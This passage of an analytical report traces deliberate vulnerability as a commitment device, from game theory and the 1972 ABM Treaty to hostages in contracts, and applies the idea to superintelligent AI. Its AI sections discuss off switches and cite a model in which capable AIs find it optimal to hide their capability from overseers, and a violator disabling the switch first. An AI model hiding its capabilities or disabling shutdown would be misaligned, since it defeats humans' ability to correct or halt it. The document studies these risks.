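# Deliberate vulnerability as a commitment by a powerful party, from the ABM Treaty to superintelligent AI

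## What it means to stay vulnerable on purpose

A promise is hard to believe when the party making it is strong enough to break it without penalty, even if that party means to keep it. One remedy is deliberate vulnerability, in which the stronger party stays open to some harm it could have protected itself against, so that others have reason to think breaking the promise would hurt it badly or would fail. The best-known case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Some writers now ask whether a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and deception, could make a similar commitment to humans. No publicly known system fits that description, so claims about how one would behave rest on theory and on analogy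 with people and states.

In this report, the "stronger party" is the one whose promise is in doubt because it could gain by breaking it. The "weaker party" must decide whether to rely on that promise. The two may be close to equal in strength, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1972.

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

Economists call a message cheap talk when it requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, that wants to put an applicant named Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability,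 Rayco learns nothing when she says her ability is high, because she would say so in either case.

A further test of a promise about future conduct is whether being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it. Farrell and Rabin call a statement that passes this test self-committing. "I'm going to Eatery 2" passes when two friends want to eat together, because the speaker expects to find the other there. "I will work hard on our joint project" fails when each partner does better by slacking. In their example, each partner gets 7 if both work and 6 if both slack, but a partner who slacks while the other works gets 8.

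A stronger party's promise of restraint is much like the promise to work hard. The stronger party wants others to believe the promise whether or not it plans to keep it, and their belief, if anything, makes the promise easier to break. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general result for talk about hidden facts, which is that the talk carries no information in any equilibrium if the sender always wants the same response from the listener. People seem to be more honest than this result implies. Farrell and Rabin interpret some bargaining experiments as a sign that certain people tell the truth despite an incentive to lie. This is somewhat reassuring in a wage negotiation, but less so when a mistake would be permanent.

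So far the problem has been that the weaker party cannot see what the stronger one intends. Even if it could, a second problem would remain. Rayco and Sally can illustrate it too, though this example is not Farrell and Rabin's. Rayco offers to pay for a year of training if Sally promises to stay on afterwards at her present wage. She means to keep the promise, but once she is trained, other firms will offer her more, and she will be able to ask for a raise or leave. Both can foresee this, so Rayco may well decline to train her, and both lose even though neither has hidden anything.

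This is the commitment problem, and its standard treatment comes from the study of war. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that under very broad conditions there are settlements which both sides would prefer to a costly fight. Why, then, would rational states ever fight? One of his answers is that power shifts. In his model two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will rise to p₂ in the next period and stay there. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will put up with short of war. B foresees this and compares fighting now with the best peace on offer. Even if A concedes everything in the first period, B does better to attack when

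δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to this one. In words, B attacks if its expected decline is large relative to what war would cost it. What B fears is the peace it would have to accept later, and it need not expect A ever to attack. A promise of restraint from A would avert the war if B could rely on it, but no third party exists to enforce it. Fearon stresses that the distrust comes from the situation. B knows A's motives perfectly well.

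Fearon's example is 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia might have wanted to promise not to press so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would still have had strong reason to press, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon claims that this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

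In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory. In each, a large, rapid shift in power breaks the bargain. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, sufficiently patient states fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If power shifts more slowly, the rising side can keep the other satisfied period by period.

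People often keep inconvenient promises because they will need to be trusted again. Fearon uses two gunslingers to show when this incentive fails. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. However long they expect to share the town, future dealings cannot hold them to a truce, because the victim of a breach would not be alive to retaliate. Their reputation with others might still matter, but it counts for little where a breach would leave nobody able to respond.

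### The power to bind oneself

Fearon notes in passing that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. The economist Schelling (1956) had stated this paradox in general terms forty years earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining*, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

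Schelling's example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets his price by removing one of his own options. Schelling points out that the seller can get around the bet by paying the third person to release the buyer. The bet also achieves nothing unless the seller understands it.

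The house buyer binds himself in order to take a larger share. A promise also binds the person who makes it, but its purpose is to make a deal possible at all. Schelling's best illustration is that corporations have the "right" to be sued as well as the right to sue. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that couldn't be sued would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side would have no recourse if the company broke its promise.

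A closer example is Schelling's kidnapper, who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but has no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that he confess to something he could be blackmailed for or, if he has nothing to confess, do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. Because the prisoner could profit from breaking his word once he is released, he secures his release by giving the kidnapper a way to hurt him.

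### Three conditions, and some cases that fail them

A party is deliberately vulnerable to some harm when it could have protected itself but chose not to, and the other side knows both facts.

A small state that could never afford missile defences is vulnerable because it is weak, not because it gave anything up. Its neighbours may be quite safe from it, but its vulnerability will last only as long as its weakness, which doesn't help if they are worried about what it will do once it grows stronger. The same is true of an AI that humans can switch off only because it can't stop them.

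Dependence can also look like deliberate vulnerability. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes humanity as holding its own future production hostage. An artificial superintelligence cannot steal what does not yet exist, so if it took everything now, it would lose whatever people would have produced later. This gives the AI a real reason for restraint, but its vulnerability would be deliberate only if it could have made itself independent of human production and had declined to.

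A party may also be vulnerable without knowing it. A bank's vault, for example, might have a flaw that its managers have never noticed. They could have repaired it, but they never decided to leave it there. A rival who discovers the flaw can harm the bank, but the bank's promises are no more reliable than before, because a penalty can't restrain a party that doesn't know about it. If the managers find out, they will have to choose whether to repair the flaw, and they presumably will.

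A stronger party may also only pretend to be vulnerable, for example by handing over the key to a switch it has already disconnected. The weaker party then believes that the conditions hold, when in fact the stronger party has protected itself. This is the worst of these cases for the weaker party, because it extends trust and gets no restraint in return. In the opposite case, the stronger party does leave itself vulnerable but cannot convince anyone of it. It is restrained and gains nothing by it, and Schelling would call its sacrifice a "needless surrender of flexibility".

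The definition is imprecise because whether a party "could have protected itself" depends partly on cost. A party that declines a ruinously expensive defence gives up less than one that declines a cheap defence. A party that stays vulnerable this year may also choose differently next year, so it must also promise not to build the protection later. That second promise can face the same commitment problem as the one it supports. It helps only if ending the vulnerability is harder, slower or easier to detect than the breach it guards against.

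### Punishing a breach and halting one

The stronger party leaves the weaker party a retained means, which is a working way to harm or halt the stronger party. A retained means can work by punishment, where the breach succeeds but the weaker party then inflicts enough harm that the breach was not worth it. Nuclear retaliation is the usual model. A retained means can also work by halting, where the weaker party stops the breach before the stronger party benefits from it, as when an operator cuts the power to a data centre in time.

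Punishment and halting fail in different ways. Punishment has to be large relative to the gain from a breach, and somebody has to be willing to inflict it after the damage is done. Schelling saw that a person who threatens mutual harm often has no incentive to carry out the threat once it has failed to deter, so the other side may doubt it from the start. A threat to halt the breach is less open to that doubt, because the weaker party plainly gains by carrying it out when it matters. But the weaker party must notice the breach and act before it is complete, and a competent violator might well start by disabling the switch. If the stronger party loses nothing beyond the failed attempt, it is also free to try again.

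*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how punishment weakens as an AI becomes more capable. It measures the loss that humans can impose on the AI as a fraction of what the AI could produce toward its goals. If that loss does not grow as fast as the AI's capability, the fraction shrinks toward zero. For example, a fixed loss equal to a tenth of the AI's output becomes a hundredth once the output is ten times larger. Halting the AI does not weaken in this way, because it denies the whole gain whatever its size, though a more capable AI would presumably be harder to halt.

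In Mohseni's model, humans can also halt before any breach, by stopping the transition to a more capable and independent AI. They do so when they expect the later terms to be worse for them than the present ones, which puts them in the position of Fearon's declining state. Sometimes both sides would have been better off going on. A credible promise about the later terms would prevent that loss, but the means of enforcing it would have to bind an AI that may one day outthink its enforcers. Humans can also halt a cooperative AI by mistake. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a game in which humans either trust an advanced AI or pre-empt it. If they pre-empt one that would have cooperated, they lose its benefits and bear the losses from the shutdown, and the AI gets nothing.

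### Means that humans impose and means that an AI leaves in place

Most work on controlling AI concerns safeguards that humans impose. They build and protect an off switch, or try to train systems that will not resist its use. Researchers call the second task the shutdown problem, and it is contested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the problem supports fears of catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions, and that the proposed technical solutions considerably reduce performance. Deliberate vulnerability concerns a safeguard that the AI could remove but leaves in place.

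How much this matters depends on whether humans could keep any means of control over a superintelligence against its will. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought according to which humans can never regain control once someone activates a superintelligent AI without having solved alignment (the problem of giving it the goals its makers intend). If that is right, humans would keep only the means of control that the AI left them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Mohseni cites, holds instead that AI systems will stay subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. On his view, the question of chosen vulnerability hardly comes up.

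The two kinds can also overlap. Suppose humans install an off switch and train an AI to leave it alone, and the AI later becomes able to disable the switch but does not. Humans imposed the switch and, in a sense, the habit of respecting it. Yet once the AI can disable the switch, it stays vulnerable by leaving the switch in place, even though the switch itself has not changed. Humans may not know that the AI has gained this ability. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt a highly capable AI on learning how capable it was, all such AIs, including well-meaning ones, do best to hide their capability, provided they are not too common and hiding it is easy enough. But an AI that hides its ability to disable the switch gets no credit for leaving it alone, and revealing the ability may give humans a reason to use the switch.

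## The ABM Treaty and mutual vulnerability by agreement

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty in Moscow that left nearly every American and Soviet city open to the other side's missiles. An anti-ballistic missile system tracks incoming missiles by radar and destroys them in flight with interceptor missiles, and the treaty kept both countries from building one large enough to protect their people. Each country had to convince the other that it would not start a nuclear war, and decide whether to believe the same promise from the other. Breaking that promise would have meant launching a first strike, an attack intended to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it could use them.

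### Why a shield over cities can look like a threat

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, made the official case against defending cities. He started from the claim that fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack. Each side therefore needs a second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, and the other side has to know that this force would do unbearable damage. McNamara called this capability "assured destruction".

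The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which draws on a 1971 book by two of McNamara's former analysts, gives the standard for sufficient damage as 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The analysts calculated that 100 delivered warheads of about one megaton each would kill some 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200 warheads the figures rose to 21 and 72 percent, and each further warhead added less. The threshold was a judgment that changed over time, and Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, notes that McNamara had started with 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry.

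By either standard the United States had plenty of weapons. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, McNamara claimed that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as counting more than 2,200 on alert. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a critic of the doctrine, added the word "mutual" to "assured destruction", giving it the acronym MAD.

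Defending one side's cities weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, even if the defence is too small to stop a full attack. In a hypothetical case, each side has 1,000 missiles and one side can also intercept 200. If the undefended side attacks first, 800 missiles still get through. But if the defended side attacks first and destroys 850 of its rival's missiles on the ground, only 150 remain to retaliate, and the defence can stop them all. A rival may therefore see city defences as preparation for an attack.

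A rival that sees it this way can build more missiles until enough of them would survive and get through, or it can fire early in a crisis for fear of losing the missiles it has. Both responses are bad for the side that built the shield. McNamara estimated the effects of the first response in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* in late 1966, when the American Nike-X system was nearly ready for production. He compared a light defence costing about $10 billion, with extra protection for 25 cities, to a heavy one costing about $19 billion, with extra protection for 50. The table gives his estimates of American deaths, in millions, in an all-out war in 1976.

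| US defence | Soviets strike first, no Soviet build-up | Soviets strike first, after a build-up | US strikes first, no Soviet build-up | US strikes first, after a build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| Light | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Heavy | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

By these estimates, a Soviet build-up of 200 mobile missiles against the light defence, or 650 against the heavy one, would cancel most of the protection. McNamara thought it most unrealistic to suppose that the Soviet Union would not react. If a shield could cut American deaths after an American first strike from 80 million to 5 million, Soviet planners would have to worry that an American president might one day consider such a strike. McNamara had told Johnson in an earlier memorandum that the Soviets already seemed to view American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as Americans viewed theirs.

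Whether offence was cheaper than defence, as is often claimed, depended on how much destruction each side believed it needed to be able to inflict. If Soviet leaders thought that the ability to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could offset every $4 of American defence with $1 of missiles. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have had to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar.

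If these premises hold, both sides are safer when their cities stay open to attack, as long as their second-strike forces are secure. If those forces were exposed too, each side could hope to disarm the other by firing first, and would fear that the other might do the same. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) compares a stand-off between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. He draws the uncomfortable conclusion that a weapon able to destroy cities but not the enemy's missiles has a certain virtue, because it tempts neither side to strike first.

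### The Soviet case for defence

Soviet leaders at first found this perverse. In February 1967 the British prime minister and foreign secretary put the argument to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in London. Kosygin called the Western position "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to an American official's notes from the British record (State Department, *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs*, 1967). He thought a country that built defences and no new offensive weapons was plainly concerned with defending itself. At a news conference during the visit he denied that defensive systems cause arms races, as Anderson (1967) reported in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*.

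McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin in person that June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. A photograph caption from the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk over lunch. Kosygin also complained to Johnson about an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* reports that Kosygin said he was still shocked by the speech.

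His objection was largely moral, and it has some force. Most people expect a government to protect them if it can, and it is strange for one to treat their exposure as useful. But in London Kosygin had also conceded the point McNamara's argument depends on, saying he fully understood that when one side builds defences, the other has a reason to develop new offensive weapons. He added that defences were very costly. He preferred that all countries perfect their defences or that all of them give up nuclear weapons, but neither was realistic.

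According to a record in the National Security Archive, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated to an American official in August 1967 that his government had debated the matter at length. Soviet leaders had not necessarily adopted McNamara's theory by the time they signed the treaty. They may have wanted to save money, or to stop the Americans from building something better than their own Galosh interceptors around Moscow, which McNamara thought far inferior to Nike-X. Two sides don't need to share a theory to make this kind of commitment, as long as each has its own reasons to keep to the terms.

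### What the treaty prohibited

Article I of the 1972 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, commits each party not to deploy ABM systems for a defence of its territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". The remaining articles turn this general rule into limits on particular equipment.

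Article III made two exceptions, allowing each country to defend one area around its capital and another containing silos for intercontinental missiles. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and up to 100 interceptors, for a total of 200 per side in the State Department's summary. According to the official account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a country's two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence. In 1974 the two governments signed a protocol limiting each country to one area. The Soviet Union kept the area around Moscow and the United States kept a missile field, and each could switch once.

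The exception for missile silos fits McNamara's reasoning, since defending them helps a second-strike force survive. The exception for a capital is harder to justify that way. One can argue that somebody has to survive to order retaliation or call it off, but the exception also suited the Soviet Union, which was already building defenses around Moscow. In 1966 McNamara had expected those defenses to include 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971, just below the ceiling that the treaty later set.

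The limits on radar took long and difficult negotiations. Around a capital, a country could have radars in no more than six complexes, each at most three kilometres across. At a missile field, it could have two large phased-array radars and 18 smaller radars. Phased-array radars steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could detect an attack but would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. The Soviet Union later broke this rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk.

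Radars mattered because of breakout time, the time a party needs to complete a reversal, meaning any step that ends its own vulnerability. McNamara's memorandum gives a rough idea of breakout time. If Johnson had ordered either version of Nike-X in January 1967, the first units would have been ready in fiscal year 1971 and the whole system in 1974 or 1975. A country that already had the radars could presumably have gone faster, which is why the treaty covers the base for a defence as well as the defence itself.

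Article V prohibited the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. Under Article VI neither side could give other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop ballistic missiles. In 1966 American intelligence analysts had disagreed about whether a Soviet system known as Tallinn, with at least 22 complexes, was only for use against bombers or could also intercept missiles. Each side relied mainly on satellites to check the other's compliance, and either could withdraw on six months' notice.

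### Did the two countries choose to be vulnerable?

The treaty is a doubtful case of deliberate vulnerability, because it is unclear whether either country could have protected itself. McNamara estimated that 70 million or more Americans would die in a nuclear war even with the heavy defence, once the Soviet Union had reacted to it. *Status of the Development of the Antiballistic Missile Systems*, an American paper from the period, argues that if defence had been "a true shield", there would have been no controversy and the United States would have decided to deploy it long before.

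Nike-Zeus, the predecessor of Nike-X, had intercepted 10 of 14 targets in tests in 1962 and 1963. But a real attacker could surround its warheads with decoys, blind the defence's radars with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, or send more warheads than the defence could handle. McNamara expected that even after about 100 test shots, nobody would know how the system would cope with a large, sophisticated attack.

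The United States also had political and financial reasons to hold back. According to the Office of the Historian, protecting only 25 cities would have been hard to justify to voters in all the others. *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* attributes the long delay in deploying a system partly to its ineffectiveness and partly to its cost, at a time when Johnson wanted to restrain military spending for the sake of his domestic programmes. Nixon's officials did not claim to have given up much either. In *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of notes on how to present the agreements, they planned to stress that deployments of Safeguard, the American ABM system, would be limited in any case. They also warned that an ABM race might not win political support. Because these notes were meant to help sell the agreements, they may understate what the United States gave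 up, but it closed its only ABM site in 1976 even though the treaty allowed it to keep one.

Partial defences were a real option, so the treaty did more than acknowledge a weakness neither country could cure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended deploying Nike-X in 1966, and Congress voted about $168 million to prepare for production. McNamara said that a shield would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", yet by his own estimates the heavy defence would still have saved 25 million Americans if the Soviet Union had struck first after its build-up. A government that cared only about its own losses, and did not expect the build-up to make war more likely, might have thought that worth $19 billion.

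The treaty also had no end date, and it covered weapons that did not yet exist, such as interceptors in space. Neither country could have made its cities safe in 1972, but either could have kept trying, and each gave the other some assurance that it would not. To that extent the vulnerability was deliberate, although the two sides mostly gave up defences they might have built later.

### Did the treaty restrain offence?

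A country that knows its missiles will get through has less need to build more of them. The treaty's preamble relies on this reasoning when it calls limits on missile defence a "substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The American and Soviet arsenals still grew. *The Failure of the ABM Treaty*, a 2001 paper from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that the years after 1972 saw the largest and fastest expansion of strategic arsenals in history by nearly every measure.

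The institute's explanation is that around 1974 long-range missiles became accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. The absence of defence, which was supposed to guarantee retaliation, now also left the retaliatory forces open to attack. A side with a large enough lead could hope to destroy most of the other's weapons and then deter it from using the rest by continuing to threaten its cities. The natural remedy was to defend the silos, which would have strengthened retaliation without threatening anyone, but the treaty allowed this at only one missile field. According to the institute, this limit made building more offensive missiles especially attractive to Soviet planners and left the United States looking for awkward substitutes, such as missiles on railway cars.

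Supporters of the treaty can't easily dismiss this objection, because it rests on their own premise that second-strike forces should be safe. The best reply is probably that radars and interceptors around many missile fields would have shortened the time a country needed to break out of the treaty and defend its cities. It is also uncertain how much protection the limit sacrificed in 1972, since *Special SALT Brief* described the dedicated defence of silos as still only a concept. But the loss grew as missiles became more accurate, and a treaty of unlimited duration was slow to adapt.

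Much of the American build-up was planned years before the treaty, partly as an answer to the defences around Moscow, which is another problem for the critics. McNamara's 1966 memorandum already projected 6,931 American missile warheads for mid-1976, against 1,083 to 1,608 on the Soviet side. His list of measures to offset changes in Soviet forces included the Poseidon submarine missile and the Minuteman III, which would carry three separately aimed warheads. This supports the claim that defence provokes offence, but it also shows that limiting the defences did not eliminate the missiles meant to counter them.

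Defenders of the treaty argue that the arms race would have been worse without it. They also argue that it made later cuts in offensive weapons possible, because a country can safely give up missiles only if it expects the remaining ones to get through. Nobody can test the first claim directly. The second is plausible, although the institute attributes the later restraint to the end of the Cold War. Kosygin, by contrast, had predicted in London that any money saved on defence would go into offensive weapons.

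In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a Texas National Security Review essay on Schelling's ideas, the historian Gavin (2026) comes close to saying that this happened. He finds that after 1972 both sides respected the numerical limits and competed on the quality of their weapons instead, which was more expensive and arguably more dangerous. The United States spent enormous sums on the MX missile, the Trident D-5, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Soviet generals who disliked the treaty pressed Brezhnev to deploy the SS-20, a missile aimed at Western Europe, and its deployment set off the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War. Nixon had wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe in the theory behind the treaty he signed.

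Gavin also asks why the treaty was needed. If nuclear weapons are so destructive that no defence can work, then both sides are vulnerable whether they agree to it or not. Few American experts expected the Soviet system to be effective, so the United States might have done better to let Moscow waste its money. This is a serious problem for the view that vulnerability was unavoidable and yet needed a treaty to protect it. Supporters of that view have to reply that a poor defence may still frighten a rival and may later become a good one. Both fears are reasonable, but they imply that the treaty was a precaution against a danger of unknown size.

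Gavin also doubts that weapons were ever the main issue. He dates the political settlement in Europe to 1963, when the United States accepted that West Germany would not have nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. The United States then had an overwhelming nuclear advantage. US-Soviet relations deteriorated in the 1970s, after the treaties had put mutual vulnerability in place. Gavin claims only that vulnerability failed to bring good relations, not that it caused the decline. He also points out that Schelling recommended exploiting the shared danger as well as containing it. In a memorandum that Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling proposed planning for nuclear strikes meant to show resolve and raise the level of risk. Two parties that can destroy each other may both be reluctant to start a war, but one may still try to exploit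 the other's reluctance.

Part of the disagreement is about what the treaty was for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and argues that the Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty. Growing arsenals count heavily against the treaty if it was meant to lead to disarmament, but less if it was meant to keep either side from believing it could win by striking first. The record after 1972 refutes the hope that leaving cities undefended against missiles would be enough to end the arms race. The institute's claim that the treaty made the race worse is much harder to establish.

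### When the rival is weaker

McNamara's case against a shield assumed a rival that could afford to overcome it. In the same 1966 memorandum, he took a different view of China, which had just launched a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles. A limited system costing about $4 billion might keep American deaths from a Chinese attack in the mid-1970s below two million if China had 75 missiles, and might prevent them altogether if it had 25 or fewer.

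In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a system of this kind, in the same speech in which he warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" with the Soviet Union (University of Toronto Libraries, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). European governments were uneasy. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported from London that the British Foreign Office feared "dangerous repercussions" in Moscow from a system ostensibly directed at China. A defence against a weak rival can thus also alarm a strong one, which has no guarantee that the defence will stay small. The American government also chose protection over vulnerability where protection seemed feasible.

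Similar reasoning ended the treaty. President George W. Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and it took effect in June 2002. His administration wanted protection against missiles from "rogue states" and objected in particular to the ban on mobile and space-based systems, as Dawn explained in *The ABM Treaty*. The United States has since based interceptors in Alaska and California, and Russia has kept a system around Moscow, according to the reference article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The American system stayed small, and both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads for years. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

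The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought that Bush had given the wrong reason for the right policy. It worried about what it called "inverted deterrence". If many middling powers can each threaten an American city, the United States will hesitate to send forces abroad, and its allies will have less reason to rely on those forces. Gavin describes the same problem in the Cold War. West Germany agreed to do without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend it, and the promise was believable only if an American president might use nuclear weapons first, at the risk of American cities. For this reason, he argues, American leaders never fully accepted mutual vulnerability. The vulnerability that made their promise to the Soviet Union more credible also weakened their promise to West Germany.

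These arguments come together in the debate over whether the United States should accept that it is vulnerable to China. Advocates of acceptance repeat McNamara's premises. They argue that China can respond to a shield by adding missiles and warheads, and that it might use its force early in a crisis if it feared losing it. Since China can already hit American cities, they say, the United States would lose little by admitting its vulnerability and might get restraint in return. But the admission would have to cover offensive missiles as well as defences, because a promise not to build a shield would do little to reassure China if American missiles could destroy most of its force on the ground.

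Opponents worry about allies in Asia, who are in something like West Germany's old position. They can also cite the stability-instability paradox, the idea that if neither side dares to start a nuclear war, either may feel freer to start a smaller one, for instance over Taiwan. Gavin notes that until quite recently China seemed relaxed about facing two rivals with far larger arsenals, which is awkward for both camps. Perhaps a weaker power doesn't need the stronger one to declare itself vulnerable, as long as a few of its own weapons would probably survive an attack. Or perhaps China was relaxed because American defences were so limited, and would worry if they grew.

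American policy has since moved away from accepting vulnerability. For two decades after the withdrawal, successive administrations built defences against small arsenals such as North Korea's and relied on deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield against attacks by major powers as well, including interceptors in space. In May he said the programme, by then called Golden Dome, would cost about $175 billion and be complete in about three years. Article I of the ABM Treaty had prohibited a defence of the whole country. Under Trump's order, the United States also aims to guarantee its second-strike capability, so it now intends to protect both its weapons and its cities.

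The limits on offensive weapons have lapsed as well. The 2010 New START treaty restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia can now respond to an American shield by deploying more warheads than the treaty allowed, and China was never a party to it. If McNamara's premises are right, both countries will build more warheads as the United States builds the shield.

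### When only one side is strong

The United States and the Soviet Union could each respond if the other began to protect itself. McNamara expected a Soviet build-up in response to Nike-X, and it would have cancelled most of the system's benefit, so the United States had a reason to hold back whatever its intentions. A much weaker party cannot respond this way. In 1967 China could not have stopped the United States from building a shield or quickly built enough missiles to overcome one. China therefore depended on American restraint, or on the shield failing.

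Each superpower also had its own weapons for retaliation, which it had not received from the other and could repair, hide and replace as it saw fit. A weaker party that has only kept an existing means of retaliation may be unable to replace it if the stronger party takes it away.

A superintelligence would also face a different exchange. In 1972 each government gave up a nationwide missile defense and got the same concession from a rival that could have destroyed it. A superintelligence would be far stronger than everyone else, so it would gain little safety from their restraint. If it could protect itself easily and reliably, it would also give up much more than Nixon or Brezhnev did by remaining exposed. It would have a reason to stay vulnerable only if it wanted something else from the weaker parties or valued keeping its word.

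## When something at risk makes a promise worth keeping

A party far stronger than everyone else may have little to fear from them, so a penalty for breaking its word may have to come from something it has put within their reach. Economists call this a hostage, something the promiser values and loses if it breaks the promise. A hostage may be a person, a city, a sum of money or a building full of computers. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, group hostages with drinking wine from the same glass and with holding gang meetings somewhere so public that neither gang could escape after killing the other.

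### Hostages in trade

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to ordinary business contracts. He thought that firms protect themselves with private arrangements that work like hostages, and that courts often enforce promises less expertly or at greater cost than lawyers and economists tended to assume.

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) models a producer who must buy equipment that is useless for any other purpose, and a buyer who may later cancel the order. The figures below are invented but follow Williamson's formulas. The equipment costs 15, and making the product costs another 20. The buyer learns what the product is worth to him only after the producer has bought the equipment, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

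If the buyer can cancel for free, the producer has to charge 50 to break even. At that price the buyer takes delivery half the time, so the producer's margin of 30 per delivery just covers the equipment on average. But the buyer cancels even when the product is worth 40 to him and would cost only 20 to make.

Now suppose the buyer posts a bond of 15, which the producer keeps if the buyer cancels. The price can fall to 35, because the producer recovers the cost of the equipment either way. Since cancelling costs the buyer 15, he takes delivery whenever the product is worth at least 20 to him, which is exactly when it is worth making. His average gain rises from 12.5 to 17. The producer breaks even under both contracts, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of the hostage he gave.

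Giving a hostage, something of value put at risk to back a promise, need not be a sign of weakness or coercion. Williamson gives the example of a franchise company that leases each outlet its land on short terms. A franchisee who lets quality slip can lose the site, along with any investment in it that cannot be moved. Williamson argues that the franchisees might have invented this rule themselves, even though the company appears to be dictating terms, because each of them suffers when another damages the shared name.

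### Binding, compensating and revealing

Raub's *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (2004) distinguishes three ways a hostage can make trust possible. It can bind the giver by making a breach less attractive, compensate the victim if a breach happens anyway, and reveal something about the giver that the other side can't observe.

Different hostages do these things to different degrees. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) considers an employer who wants to invest in a new employee but fears that he will leave, the problem Rayco had with Sally. The employee could sign a contract to repay part of his training costs if he quits early, which would bind him and compensate the employer. Or he could buy a house near the office. Moving again would be a loss to him, but the employer would get nothing from it.

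The employer may also learn something from the purchase of the house, since an employee who expects no offers from elsewhere gives up less by buying it. If only such employees buy, the purchase is a costly signal, an act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone with other plans.

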